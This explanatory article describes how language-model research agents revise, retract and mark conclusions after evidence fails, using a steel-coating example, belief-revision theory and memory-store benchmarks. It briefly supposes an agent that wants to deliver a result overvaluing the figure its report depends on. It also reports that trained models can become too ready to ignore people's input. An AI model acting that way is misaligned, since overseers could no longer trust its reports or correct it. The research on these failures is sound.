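For C1, the routine requires only a few file reads and one line of arithmetic. It takes much more work when the evidence fills many files or the analysis runs for hours, so an agent might reserve it for conclusions that other work depends on. The last step matters because the old record may contain something that the new calculation missed, such as a reason for excluding a sample.

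### Naming the anchor

Kraishan also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It adds one line to the prompt and a few words to the output. Anchoring fell on all five test problems, but only by 0.015 from an average of about 0.16, on a scale with a maximum of 1. That is a reduction of roughly a tenth, and with five problems it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Two of the seven models did not improve.

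An agent could add "The saved answer is 25%, and it assumes that note A is right" to its notes before it reviews C1. The assumption is probably more useful to record than the number, because the agent then knows what to check. If the agent can avoid seeing the 25% until it has a new answer, it doesn't need to include that number in the note.

### When to trust the old conclusion

Keeping an answer after an update is sometimes correct. On one set of problems in DERELAB, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the updates that had no bearing on the conclusion. GPT-5.1 did so after less than 1%, but it was also one of the models most prone to keep a first answer that had become wrong. Training an agent only to revise more often may make it retract conclusions that still hold.

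Bayes' rule shows when a surprising result is too weak to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the agent puts the odds that coated steel loses less metal than bare steel (C2) at 99 to 1. Then one coated sample shows unusually high loss, a result five times as likely if C2 is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 99 to 5, which is still a probability of about 95%. The agent should keep C2 and perhaps inspect that sample.

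The agent can't use the same reasoning to defend C1 against the recalibration, because its confidence in C1 depended on note A being right, and the recalibration shows that note A was wrong. Confidence in an old conclusion counts against new evidence only to the extent that the reasons for that confidence would still hold if the new evidence were right.

If the agent had also weighed the samples before and after exposure and found losses of 40 and 30 micrometres, C1 would have support that didn't depend on the gauge. A reading of 55 on the reference sample would then be a reason to check that sample's certificate before changing C1.

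## Deciding whether to keep, change or withdraw a conclusion

An agent that finds a fault in its evidence can keep each conclusion that used that evidence, replace it with a new one, or withdraw it and leave the question open. In the steel study, this choice is hardest in the days between learning that note A is unreliable and recalibrating the gauge, because the agent has lost some of its evidence and has nothing to replace it with.

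### Giving up no more than necessary

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such choices since the 1970s under the name of belief revision. The dominant theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and goes by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences logically imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out its three kinds of change:

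- Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, as when the agent saves its first gauge reading.
- Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. The agent contracts when it gives up "the gauge reads 5 micrometres too high".
- Revision adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it. The agent revises when the recalibration shows that the gauge reads 5 micrometres too low.

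AGM builds revision out of the other two. If *K* is the set of beliefs, *p* the new belief and ¬*p* its negation, then

*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*,

where \* stands for revision, ÷ for contraction and + for expansion. The agent first gives up what contradicts *p* and then adds *p*. For saved notes, this order is also the safer one. If the agent saved the new figure of 20% before withdrawing the old 25%, a session that started in between would find both on file as current.

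A contraction should lose as few beliefs as possible, but logic alone often doesn't determine which ones. C1 follows from M1, M2 and note A together. If a later experiment shows that C1 is wrong, giving up any one of the three would remove the contradiction. AGM uses a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, in which the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value go first. A research agent would do better to rank the beliefs supporting a conclusion by how well somebody has checked them. Note A, the least checked of the three, would then go first. Ranking by value is risky because an agent that wants to deliver a result may place the highest value on the figure its report depends on.

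AGM also assumes that an agent always accepts new information over conflicting beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists this among the standard criticisms and describes later versions of the theory that let an agent accept only part of the new information or reject it. A research agent needs these options because a new calibration can be as wrong as the old one.

### Conclusions that come back uninvited

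The most disputed part of AGM is a rule called recovery, under which an agent that removes a belief and later adds it back should regain everything it believed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Under recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either is the novel.

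The same thing could happen to C1. The 25% cut in C1 implies C2, that coated steel loses less metal, so an overcautious agent that gives up C2 has to give up C1 too. If another experiment with a different instrument then supports C2, Recovery would restore the 25% figure along with it.

Some theorists avoid this by using a belief base, which contains only the beliefs that an agent doesn't derive from others. The agent derives everything else from the base, and drops a derived belief when the base no longer supports it. Two agents can then share a belief but respond differently to the same news. If one has saved "25%" as a bare fact and the other has derived it from the readings and note A, only the second will drop the figure when note A fails. A research agent's base should consist of source records and stated assumptions, with every conclusion derived from them.

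### Whether an agent needs reasons for its beliefs

These technical choices reflect an older dispute between the foundations and coherence theories of belief. According to the foundations theory, an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason to. If it loses one reason, it should keep the belief as long as an independent reason remains, and abandon the belief once none do. According to the coherence theory, a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the agent's other beliefs.

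The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended coherence in 1986, partly by arguing that people rarely remember why they believe things. If they had to abandon every belief whose reasons they had forgotten, they would have few left. Harman concluded that people may keep a belief until they have a special reason to give it up. Gärdenfors added that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that doing so is seldom worth the effort because people rarely have to withdraw a justification.

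Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, answered both. Doyle, who had written an early truth maintenance system (a program that tracks reasons), argued that software doesn't have to reason as people do. People might even prefer a program that reasons differently if they do better with it than on their own. As for Harman's principle, a program can store "nothing has directly challenged this" as a reason, which lapses at the first challenge.

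Doyle pointed out that AGM's ranking of beliefs needs updating too, and that this probably takes no less computation than updating reasons if the ranking is to capture the same information. With simple reasons, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. But "nothing has directly challenged this" isn't a simple reason, because it depends on the absence of another belief. With reasons like that, the worst-case time grows exponentially. Doyle's answer to Harman relies on them, which somewhat weakens his answer to Gärdenfors.

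*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two theories mathematically equivalent, so the remaining question is what an agent should store in practice. Doyle makes a strong case for storing reasons. Each time an agent infers something, it already has the reason at hand, whereas it would have to rework a ranking of all its beliefs.

Harman's objection about memory has little force for an agent that can save a dependency link in a few words. The objection about effort also looks weak when re-deriving a lost result can take hours of computation, as it did in the Amazon campaign. Harman's conservatism is still useful, because an agent that demanded fresh proof of every unchallenged note would never get to new work. It also suits notes that the agent inherits without support. The agent can go on using a bare "25%" for minor purposes if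 it labels the figure as unsupported and re-derives it before anything important depends on it.

Conservatism doesn't justify keeping a conclusion whose evidence has turned out to be bad. In some psychology experiments, people receive invented feedback about themselves, learn that it was invented, and still believe it. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that this is irrational even on a coherence view. These people have learned that their reasons were bad, which is different from forgetting them. An agent that keeps C1 at 25% after reading that note A is unreliable makes the same mistake.

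### Losing one of two supports

Most of this theory treats belief as all or nothing, but losing support can also lower an agent's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on a claim and runs two independent tests. Each gives a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. The agent then learns that something was wrong with the tests:

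| What the agent learns | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; both tests stand | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One test was invalid | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One test was invalid, and a proper repeat favours the opposite 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Both tests used the same faulty gauge, so neither counts | 1 to 1 | 50% |

At 75%, the claim is still more likely to be true than false, so an agent that withdrew it would be over-retracting. But the claim may need a new status. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, for example, accepts a verdict of "supported" only at 80% or above, so this claim would no longer qualify.

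If both tests relied on a broken gauge, the probability returns to 50% but no lower, because a broken gauge isn't evidence against the claim. An agent that has saved only "two tests, 90%" can't tell whether to lower the probability to 75% or 50%. It also needs a record of which instrument each test used.

### The steel study without note A

Until someone recalibrates the gauge, the agent has to retract C1 and C3 and can keep only C2. If the gauge's maker guaranteed an error of at most 5 micrometres either way, the agent could replace C1 with a weaker conclusion, that the cut is between 20% and 25%. C3 would still be open, because the client's 22% threshold lies inside that range.

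The agent should keep C2 but replace note A in its list of support with the assumption that the gauge had the same error for both sets of samples. A constant gauge error cancels out of the 10-micrometre difference between the readings, so the agent can derive C2 again without the note. A program that withdrew everything linked to note A would withdraw C2 too. The two errors need not be exactly equal, since C2 would fail only if the gauge had overstated the loss of bare steel by at least 10 micrometres more than that of coated steel, for instance because the gauge drifted between the two sets of measurements.

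### Models that drop the answer with the reason

Many language models have trouble with cases like C2. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. After the model answers, the user withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still the right choice, because B also has the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate has the highest score and the answer should change.

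All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same.

Park and colleagues ran similar tests with bAbI, which involves keeping track of events in short stories, and with two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. They also had the models reason briefly before the second answer. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for answering directly and the second is for reasoning first.

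| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

Reasoning helped on all four tasks but didn't close the gap on three of them. The reasoning shows that after a candidate lost priority, some models excluded it altogether and compared only the other two, as if losing a reason to choose it were a reason to reject it. The low scores on the logic problems partly reflect their difficulty, since the models got over a third of them wrong before anyone withdrew anything.

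The averages also combine very different results from individual models. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17.1% of cases, fewer than the smaller Qwen3-4B (29.2%), while Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 91.1%. Park and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest current models, which may do much better.

These results look like the reverse of DERELAB's, where models often kept answers that new facts had overturned. The wording may explain part of the difference. In DERELAB, the model receives a new fact and has to work out what it implies. Here, the user says that something is withdrawn and immediately repeats the question, which a model might take as a hint that its answer was wrong. A research agent could make either mistake, depending on whether it receives a new gauge reading or a message headed "Retraction of note A".

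Instructions helped only a little. When the answer should stay the same, telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. The effect of the review instruction ranged from a gain of 8.6 points on the candidate task to a loss of 0.8 points on FOLIO.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, worked far better. When the answer should stay the same, it raised the five models' accuracy by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task, and every model reached at least 98.8% on the candidate task. But models trained only on the candidate task improved by 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks. They may have learned the pattern of that task more than the general habit of checking what evidence is left.

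### Repeated revisions and outside pressure

An agent that works for weeks will revise its beliefs many times. *AGM-Bench* tests models against AGM's rules on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems, some with several revisions in a row. All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they systematically broke the rules that require them to change as little as possible and keep unrelated beliefs as they are.

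Over several revisions, the models both kept information that the test had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both from early 2025), did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over a series. An agent can partly protect itself by working from the source records at each revision instead of from the result of the last one.

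*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates three errors a model can make when it keeps a list of possible explanations. It can change the list when new evidence adds nothing, leave it unchanged when someone corrects earlier evidence, or change it in response to remarks that contain no evidence, such as an expert's opinion or a complaint about a deadline. In one of the paper's two tasks, the model looks for a hidden rule about triples of numbers, and each time it learns whether a triple fits, it must list every rule that is still possible. In the other, it reads instruments in a circuit and lists the faults that could explain the readings.

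The main tests used two small models and a strict standard that counted a single failure in three attempts as failing. Qwen3.5-9B failed 60% of the corrections in the rule task and 63% in the circuit task. With irrelevant remarks, it failed 84% and 95% of the time, respectively. Appeals to authority caused the most failures. In a pilot with irrelevant remarks, three larger models, including GPT-5.2, made errors in 20% to 47% of cases.

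Models also had more trouble applying a correction the longer it came after the faulty evidence, which is a concern for an agent that learns weeks later that note A is faulty. A correction should reopen possibilities that the faulty evidence had ruled out, but models often continued to rate these as unlikely. Once note A is discredited, the agent has to seriously consider again that the gauge might be accurate or read too low.

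Spelling out the right procedure in the prompt had mixed effects, and it raised Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate on corrections in the rule task from 60% to 69%. When Xu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to reward models for how much their list overlapped with the correct one, failure rates fell by an average of 70.9%. Training on the rule task also cut Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate on corrections in the circuit task from 63% to 21%. This is better transfer than Park and colleagues found, but these two tasks are more alike, since both involve crossing candidates off a list.

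The rewards also made models less sensitive to irrelevant remarks, although the training included none. The researchers warn that a model could become too ready to ignore people, because in real conversations a correction may be mixed with opinions and emotions.

### Training agents to withdraw

Training can both cause and correct over-retraction. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to manage purchasing decisions in a simulation. Each planned action depends on certain facts and permissions. When one of these no longer holds, the model should withdraw the actions that depended on it, unless they have another sufficient basis.

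Without this training, the original model and two somewhat larger ones made at most 6% of the required withdrawals. After training, the share rose to between 46% and 86%. But a model trained on a first set of 3,000 scenarios also wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had other support, even though its instructions stated the rule and gave an example. Three models trained on a richer set, which included cases where other support remained, each withdrew at most one of the 34.

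The untrained models scored 0 out of 34 on the same measure because they hardly withdrew anything. They would have looked like the best of the group if only wrongful withdrawals had been counted.

The richer training also had a drawback, because it made the models more willing to withdraw actions without making them better at telling which permissions had lapsed. Some permissions in the simulation lapse when someone revokes the permission they came from, while others remain valid. In one set of tests, the three models correctly withdrew 26 to 41 of the 55 actions whose permission had lapsed, compared with 13 for the model with the first training set. But they kept only 6 to 9 of the 18 actions whose permission was still valid, compared with 12 for that model.

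Abouzahra trained each version only once, and the richer training set differed from the first in several ways, so the added cases of surviving support may not account for all of the drop from 26 errors to at most one. It is still a sensible precaution to train on pairs of cases in which the same support fails but only one conclusion should be withdrawn.

### A short decision rule

When a conclusion loses a piece of its support, the agent should:

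1. List the support that remains, including any assumptions, and check whether the same fault affects it.
2. Work out the answer again from that list alone.
3. If the answer is the same, keep the conclusion, update its support and lower its confidence if necessary.
4. If the evidence now supports a different or weaker answer, save that as a new conclusion that supersedes the old one.
5. If the evidence no longer supports any answer, retract the conclusion and record the question as open.

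## Marking the old conclusion so that it is not used again

Once the agent in the steel study has withdrawn C1, it has to change the memory store too. Otherwise a later session may find "The coating cuts metal loss by 25%" and use it. The agent has four options:

| Treatment of C1 | What the store loses | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The figure, its support and the reason for dropping it | A later session finds note A and derives 25% again | The same wrong figure comes back with a new date |
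| Overwrite 25% with 20% | The old figure and the reason for the change | Nobody can undo a mistaken update | Report R has 25%, the notes have 20%, and nothing explains the difference |
| Add a newer note with 20% | Nothing | A later session finds only the old note, or finds both and picks the wrong one | Answers switch between 25% and 20% from session to session |
| Keep it with a status, a reason and a link to its replacement | Nothing | The search tool ignores the status | Outdated entries turn up in search results as if they were current |

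### Deleting and overwriting

Deleted text can't mislead anyone, and deletion is sometimes required because privacy laws in many countries let people have their personal data erased. A store that only marks old entries can't meet this requirement. In the system described in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), even the delete command keeps the text and only records that the entry has ended. Such a store needs a separate command that removes the content. That command could leave an empty entry with the date and reason for the removal, so that the agent can see which conclusions have lost support.

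For ordinary mistakes, deleting the old conclusion makes it harder to restore if the correction proves wrong. Qin and Lu (2026) tested this in *Memory of Memory* with 140 cases. An agent learned where an object was, received a false report that it had moved, and later learned that the report was wrong, without hearing the original location again. The agent recovered the original location every time when its memory kept replaced values, and never when the same memory deleted them.

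Their system recovers by restoring the previous value, which would be risky for a research agent. Suppose C1 was originally 22.2%, based on the raw readings, and the agent changed it to 25% because of note A. Withdrawing the 25% would automatically restore the 22.2%, although nobody knows whether the gauge is accurate. An agent should re-derive an old value before restoring it.

Overwriting also depends on the model keeping the right facts. In the *Supersede* study, Patel tested agents with 78 questions about facts that change during a conversation. The agent read one session at a time, rewrote its notes of at most 300 characters after each, and could not reread the sessions. GPT-5.4 scored 77% this way, compared with 92% when it had the full conversation. Most errors occurred because the agent had dropped the relevant fact or failed to overwrite it. For example, when asked where Rachel had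 moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her.

On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversation grew from about 2 sessions to 48, and making the notes 24 times as long left it at 28%. Training on made-up examples raised a small model's score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78, in a single run. These agents could consult only their notes, so the results are a warning against overwriting the only copy of a fact. They don't apply directly to an agent that can go back to its source records.

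### Adding a newer note beside the old one

If the agent adds a note with the new figure, a search may return both the old figure and the new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The memory receives each version in order and must then return the current one. On the 468 facts held out for testing, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, because old and new versions match the question about equally well.

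Ranking the current version first doesn't stop a model from using an old one. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top result for all 468 questions, and that result was current 98.9% of the time. One memory kept the old versions, so they also appeared among the five results that the model read, while the other overwrote them. The table shows how often two models answered correctly with each memory.

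| Model | Old versions kept, no dates | Old versions overwritten, no dates | Old versions kept, dates shown | Old versions overwritten, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the old versions of statements lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM's by 29.5. Showing the year of each statement almost eliminated the drop, so an agent should at least date its notes.

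Labels don't always work this well. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement. Each of 74 questions came with four statements, including the newest version of the fact it asked about. When the researchers replaced an unrelated statement with the old version of that fact, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the old value.

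The old values often matched general knowledge, which probably made the models more likely to use them. For example, one old statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the newer one named Thomas Kyd. No model has learned the 25% in C1 from its training data, so models may be less likely to reuse C1. Both models are also small, and Qwen3 had its reasoning switched off.

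Each further change makes the current version harder to find. In another test by Qin and Lu, a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to work out an object's location from search results. It was always right after one move but right 25% of the time after eight. Numbering the moves in order raised the accuracy after eight moves to 64.3%. A memory that updated the current location as each move arrived gave the correct location every time.

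### Keeping the old conclusion with a status

The fourth option preserves an audit trail. If the client asks why report R gave 25%, the agent can look up the figure, the evidence for it and the reason it changed. Later sessions can also see the mistake in the marked entry and avoid repeating it. The agent should put a warning on note A as well, because a session that finds it unmarked could subtract 5 again.

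The status helps only if the search tool uses it. Graphiti, an open-source memory program for agents, marks outdated facts as invalid. In Murshed's tests it marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search did not use these marks. The top result was current for only 34.7% of the 150 facts tested. Putting valid facts first raised this to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

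Showing the model everything and relying on the label is not enough either. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) found that a model still asserted claims marked "unconfirmed". The model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 when it saw superseded entries as separate items, and 79 when the history was written into the text of the current entry. The difference is small, but it is in the same direction as Murshed's results. By default, a search should return only current conclusions and open questions, and the agent should open the history when it needs it.

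Qin and Lu use separate statuses for values that are outdated, wrong, withdrawn or contested. The distinction between outdated and wrong matters because earlier work that used a conclusion may still be valid if the conclusion was right until conditions changed, but all of that work needs checking if it was wrong from the start. An agent that uses only "superseded" and "retracted" can state in the recorded reason whether the conclusion was outdated or wrong.

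"Contested" is useful when two sources disagree and neither is clearly better, as when two calibrations of the gauge conflict. Qin and Lu gave an agent two conflicting reports of an object's location, then a third that settled the matter. The memory with a "contested" status flagged the conflict every time, and 97.9% of its answers were correct after the third report. With a plain archive of the reports, the model usually noticed the conflict, but only 57.1% of its final answers were correct.

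### Recording two times for each fact

A single date can't show both when a fact was true and when the agent learned it. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a memory service that stores facts as a temporal knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relationships between them. Graphiti is the software behind it. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, Graphiti tracks two timelines:

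- Valid time is the period during which the fact was true in the world.
- Transaction time is the period during which the store held the fact as part of its current picture.

When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti records when the old fact stopped being valid instead of overwriting it. The old fact stays in the store, so it can still be used to answer questions about the past. *Time and Space* (2026) gives two examples. "Was the trip still planned on 27 January?" is about valid time, the period when a fact was true, and "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" is about when the system recorded the fact.

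In the steel study, recording both times lets the agent distinguish a note that became wrong from one that was always wrong. The gauge had always read too low, so note A was never valid, and the agent only needs to record the date it stopped relying on the note. If someone had instead dropped the gauge on 1 June, note A could have been right until then. The agent would end the note's valid time on 1 June and keep C1, because it took C1's readings in May.

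Recording two times for a fact doesn't show why the fact ended, though, and it doesn't guarantee that the store can undo a mistake. In Qin and Lu's test with the false report, Graphiti kept the original location but never restored it, because it had no operation for making an invalidated fact valid again.

### A versioned memory with formal rules

In March 2026, Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, presented Kumiho, which handles memories much as programmers handle versions of code. Each item has a series of revisions that nobody can edit, and a movable tag points to the current one. To change a conclusion, Kumiho:

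1. Saves a new revision.
2. Links it to the old revision with a "supersedes" link.
3. Moves the tag to the new revision.

To withdraw a conclusion, Kumiho removes the tag or marks the whole item as deprecated, which hides it from the agent's searches. A human operator can still see it. Kumiho also saves every move of a tag, so anyone can look up which revision was current on a given date.

Park claims that Kumiho satisfies five of AGM's basic rules for revision, including the requirements to accept the new belief and to avoid contradictions in the result. Park also claims that it satisfies two rules for belief bases, relevance and core-retainment, which allow a withdrawal to remove only beliefs that helped to imply the one withdrawn. Kumiho deliberately breaks the disputed recovery rule, and Park leaves two other AGM rules as open questions. The software passed all 49 automated tests of the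 rules Park claims it follows.

The proofs apply only to simple statements made up of an item, a field and a value, and they treat different statements as logically independent. If the agent saves 20% under a new item instead of revising C1, both figures stay current, and this does not count as a contradiction under the proofs. Park leaves the agent to turn sentences into statements, choose the item to revise and find other items that conflict with it, and the proofs cover none of these steps.

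The proof of relevance also has a gap. If the agent had stored C1 and C2 in the same revision, withdrawing C1 would also remove C2. Relevance allows this only if C2 helped to imply C1, which it can't do in a logic where the two are independent. Park's proof wrongly treats being stored together as a sufficient connection. Park also offers the option of storing only one belief in each item, which avoids the problem. A research agent should use that option because it has to be able to keep C2 when it withdraws C1.

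### How nanopublications handle corrections

Scientists already have a public format with similar rules, the nanopublication, which is a small machine-readable package for a scientific claim. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes its three parts: the assertion, its provenance (how the claim came about), and publication information such as the author and date. Nobody can edit a nanopublication after its release, so an author corrects one by publishing another.

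Nanodash's *If I find an error in a nanopublication*, a help page from June 2026, explains the two ways to mark an old claim. To retract a claim, the author publishes a nanopublication stating that the earlier one no longer stands. To supersede it, the author publishes a corrected version that names the earlier one. A retraction counts only if the same identity signed both nanopublications. Anyone else can publish a comment or a competing claim. The help page is also a nanopublication and has a "supersedes" link to its earlier version.

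Retracting C1 would need only one statement, consisting of the agent's identifier, the term `npx:retracts` and C1's identifier. The documentation for nanopub, a Python library, shows this form. The library hides validly retracted items from search results by default.

But a downloaded copy of a retracted nanopublication has no retraction mark, because nobody can change the original. Scherbakov (2025) asked other users about this problem in *How to automatically find out whether a nanopublication is retracted?* Tobias Kuhn, a developer of the system, pointed to a service that returns the latest version, but an empty result could mean either that the author had retracted the item or that it was never properly published. Kuhn then added a query that also returns the retracting item. An agent that works from saved copies should run a check like this before relying on one, and its own store should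 distinguish "retracted" from "not found".

### Whether code or the model should decide

Models often choose the wrong version of a note when they see several. Code can pick the newest version instead, but it first has to recognise that two notes are about the same thing. One rule in Murshed's tests matched notes by a person's full name, and its top result was current 97.2% of the time. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", this fell to 16.9%. Filing a fact in the wrong place can also cause it to be overwritten while it is still true. One system that Spencer tested stored a permanent allergy under current health, where a passing cold replaced it.

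The newest note can also be wrong. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares a simple rule that keeps the newest note with more careful code that can leave a conflict open. Neither method uses a language model. The careful code made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another, but it settled fewer cases.

Models can judge meaning better than such rules, but letting them delete facts is risky. Murshed tested ERASE, a method in which a model reviews stored facts similar to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6, 98% of the final answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, ERASE deleted facts about people and organisations that the new fact didn't mention. The search then returned no version of 13.3% of the facts.

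*LatticeMind* (2026) combines the two approaches. Code compares the evidence and dates of conflicting claims, and a model decides between them only when that comparison doesn't. The losing claim stays in the store, marked as contested or superseded.

The model should decide whether new evidence changes a conclusion, because seeing that a gauge calibration affects a claim about a coating takes judgement. Code should then carry out the decision. It can reject a status change that has no reason, allow only one current version of each conclusion, and keep old versions out of ordinary searches. If each conclusion has a permanent ID, such as "C1", the code can identify which note the model is revising. But the code can't connect a new figure to C1 if the model saves it without having found C1, so the agent should search for related conclusions before it saves a new one.

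### C1 before, during and after recalibration

Suppose the agent learns on 9 June that note A is unreliable, and the recalibration is finished on 12 June. The store would hold the following:

| | From 12 May | From 9 June | From 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a search for C1 returns | The coating cuts metal loss by 25% | Open question: how much does the coating cut metal loss? The gauge error is unknown, so do not use the raw readings uncorrected | The coating cuts metal loss by 20% |
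| Status of version 1 (25%) | Current | Retracted | Superseded by version 2 |
| Reason for the status | None needed | Note A is unreliable | Note A was wrong from the start: the gauge reads 5 micrometres too low |
| Version 2 (20%) | Does not exist | Does not exist | Current; replaces version 1 |
| Support for the current answer | M1, M2, note A | None | M1, M2, recalibration of 12 June |
| Period when version 1 was current | 12 May onwards | 12 May to 9 June | 12 May to 9 June |

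The 9 June entry leaves out the 25%, so an assistant that reads it has no old figure to reuse. The entry also includes a warning against going back to the raw readings.

The agent never edits the claim or the support in version 1. It records each change of status as a new dated event, so the retraction of 9 June stays on record after version 2 replaces version 1. Anyone who follows a reference to version 1, for instance from report R, will find the reason for the change and a link to the 20% figure.

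## Carrying a correction through to everything built on it

By 12 June the agent has replaced the 25% in C1 with 20%. If it stops there, C3 still lists the coating as meeting the client's 22% threshold, and report R still recommends the coating. The agent also has to find everything that depended on note A and decide what to do with each item. In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out how to do this for programs that reason with symbols. In 2026, several groups adapted those methods for agents that keep notes in ordinary language.

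### Doyle's truth maintenance system

McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the idea to a master's thesis that Jon Doyle wrote at MIT in 1978. Later papers usually cite Doyle's article of 1979, *A Truth Maintenance System*. It divides a reasoning program into two parts. The problem solver draws inferences, and the truth maintenance system (TMS) records them and works out which ones the program should currently believe. It works like this:

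1. Every claim gets a node with a label, either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). "Out" does not mean false. It means that the program has no good reason to believe the claim at the moment.
2. When the problem solver infers something, it hands the TMS a justification, which lists the nodes that have to be in for the inference to hold. A justification can also list nodes that have to be out, as in "the gauge is accurate unless there is evidence to the contrary".
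3. A node is in if at least one of its justifications holds and does not lead back to the node itself.
4. When a premise goes out, the TMS follows the justifications forward and provisionally marks as out every node whose support ran through that premise.
5. It then looks for another justification for each of those nodes. Any node that has one goes back in.
6. If the program derives a contradiction, the TMS traces it back to the assumptions behind it, so that the program can give up one of those. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking.

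In the steel study, C1's only justification consists of M1, M2 and note A, and C3's consists of C1 and the client's threshold. When note A goes out, C1 goes out too, and then C3. C2 also goes out in step 4. Step 5 restores it if the agent also recorded that C2 follows from M1, M2 and the assumption that the gauge error is the same in both sets of samples. Otherwise C2 stays out, because the TMS has no information about gauges and can't derive that the error cancels.

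Justifications with an "unless" condition need care. If the agent had recorded "use the raw readings unless a calibration note applies", that justification would take effect once note A was no longer accepted, and the TMS would add the unchecked 22.2% to the accepted conclusions.

### Labels made of assumptions

A TMS of Doyle's kind holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, found this awkward for troubleshooting electronic circuits, where the program starts by assuming that every component works and has to compare what would follow if one of them did not. De Kleer's version (ATMS) labels each claim with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. For the steel study, with the two readings taken as given, the labels would be:

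| Claim | Sets of assumptions under which it holds |
|---|---|
| The cut is 25% | {gauge reads 5 too high} |
| The cut is 22.2% | {gauge is accurate} |
| The cut is 20% | {gauge reads 5 too low} |
| C2: coated steel loses less | {gauge reads 5 too high}, {gauge is accurate}, {gauge reads 5 too low}, {same error for both sets} |
| C3: the coating meets the threshold | {gauge reads 5 too high}, {gauge is accurate} |

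The ATMS also keeps a list of "nogoods", sets of assumptions that can't all be true, such as a gauge reading too high and the same gauge reading too low. The store can contain contradictory claims as long as their labels list different sets of assumptions.

After the recalibration, the agent picks the assumption that the gauge reads 5 too low and looks up which claims hold under it. It finds 20% and C2, but not C3. Nothing needs relabelling, and if the recalibration turned out to be wrong, the agent could switch back just as easily. But *n* assumptions can form 2^*n* sets, which is over a million for 20 assumptions, so such labels are practical for a handful of doubtful assumptions but not for everything in a long project.

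### When the claims are in ordinary language

Both systems receive their justifications from the problem solver and are also given the premise that has failed. An agent's notes usually provide neither. The dependency may appear as a phrase in a log file, and the failure as a remark in a message about something else.

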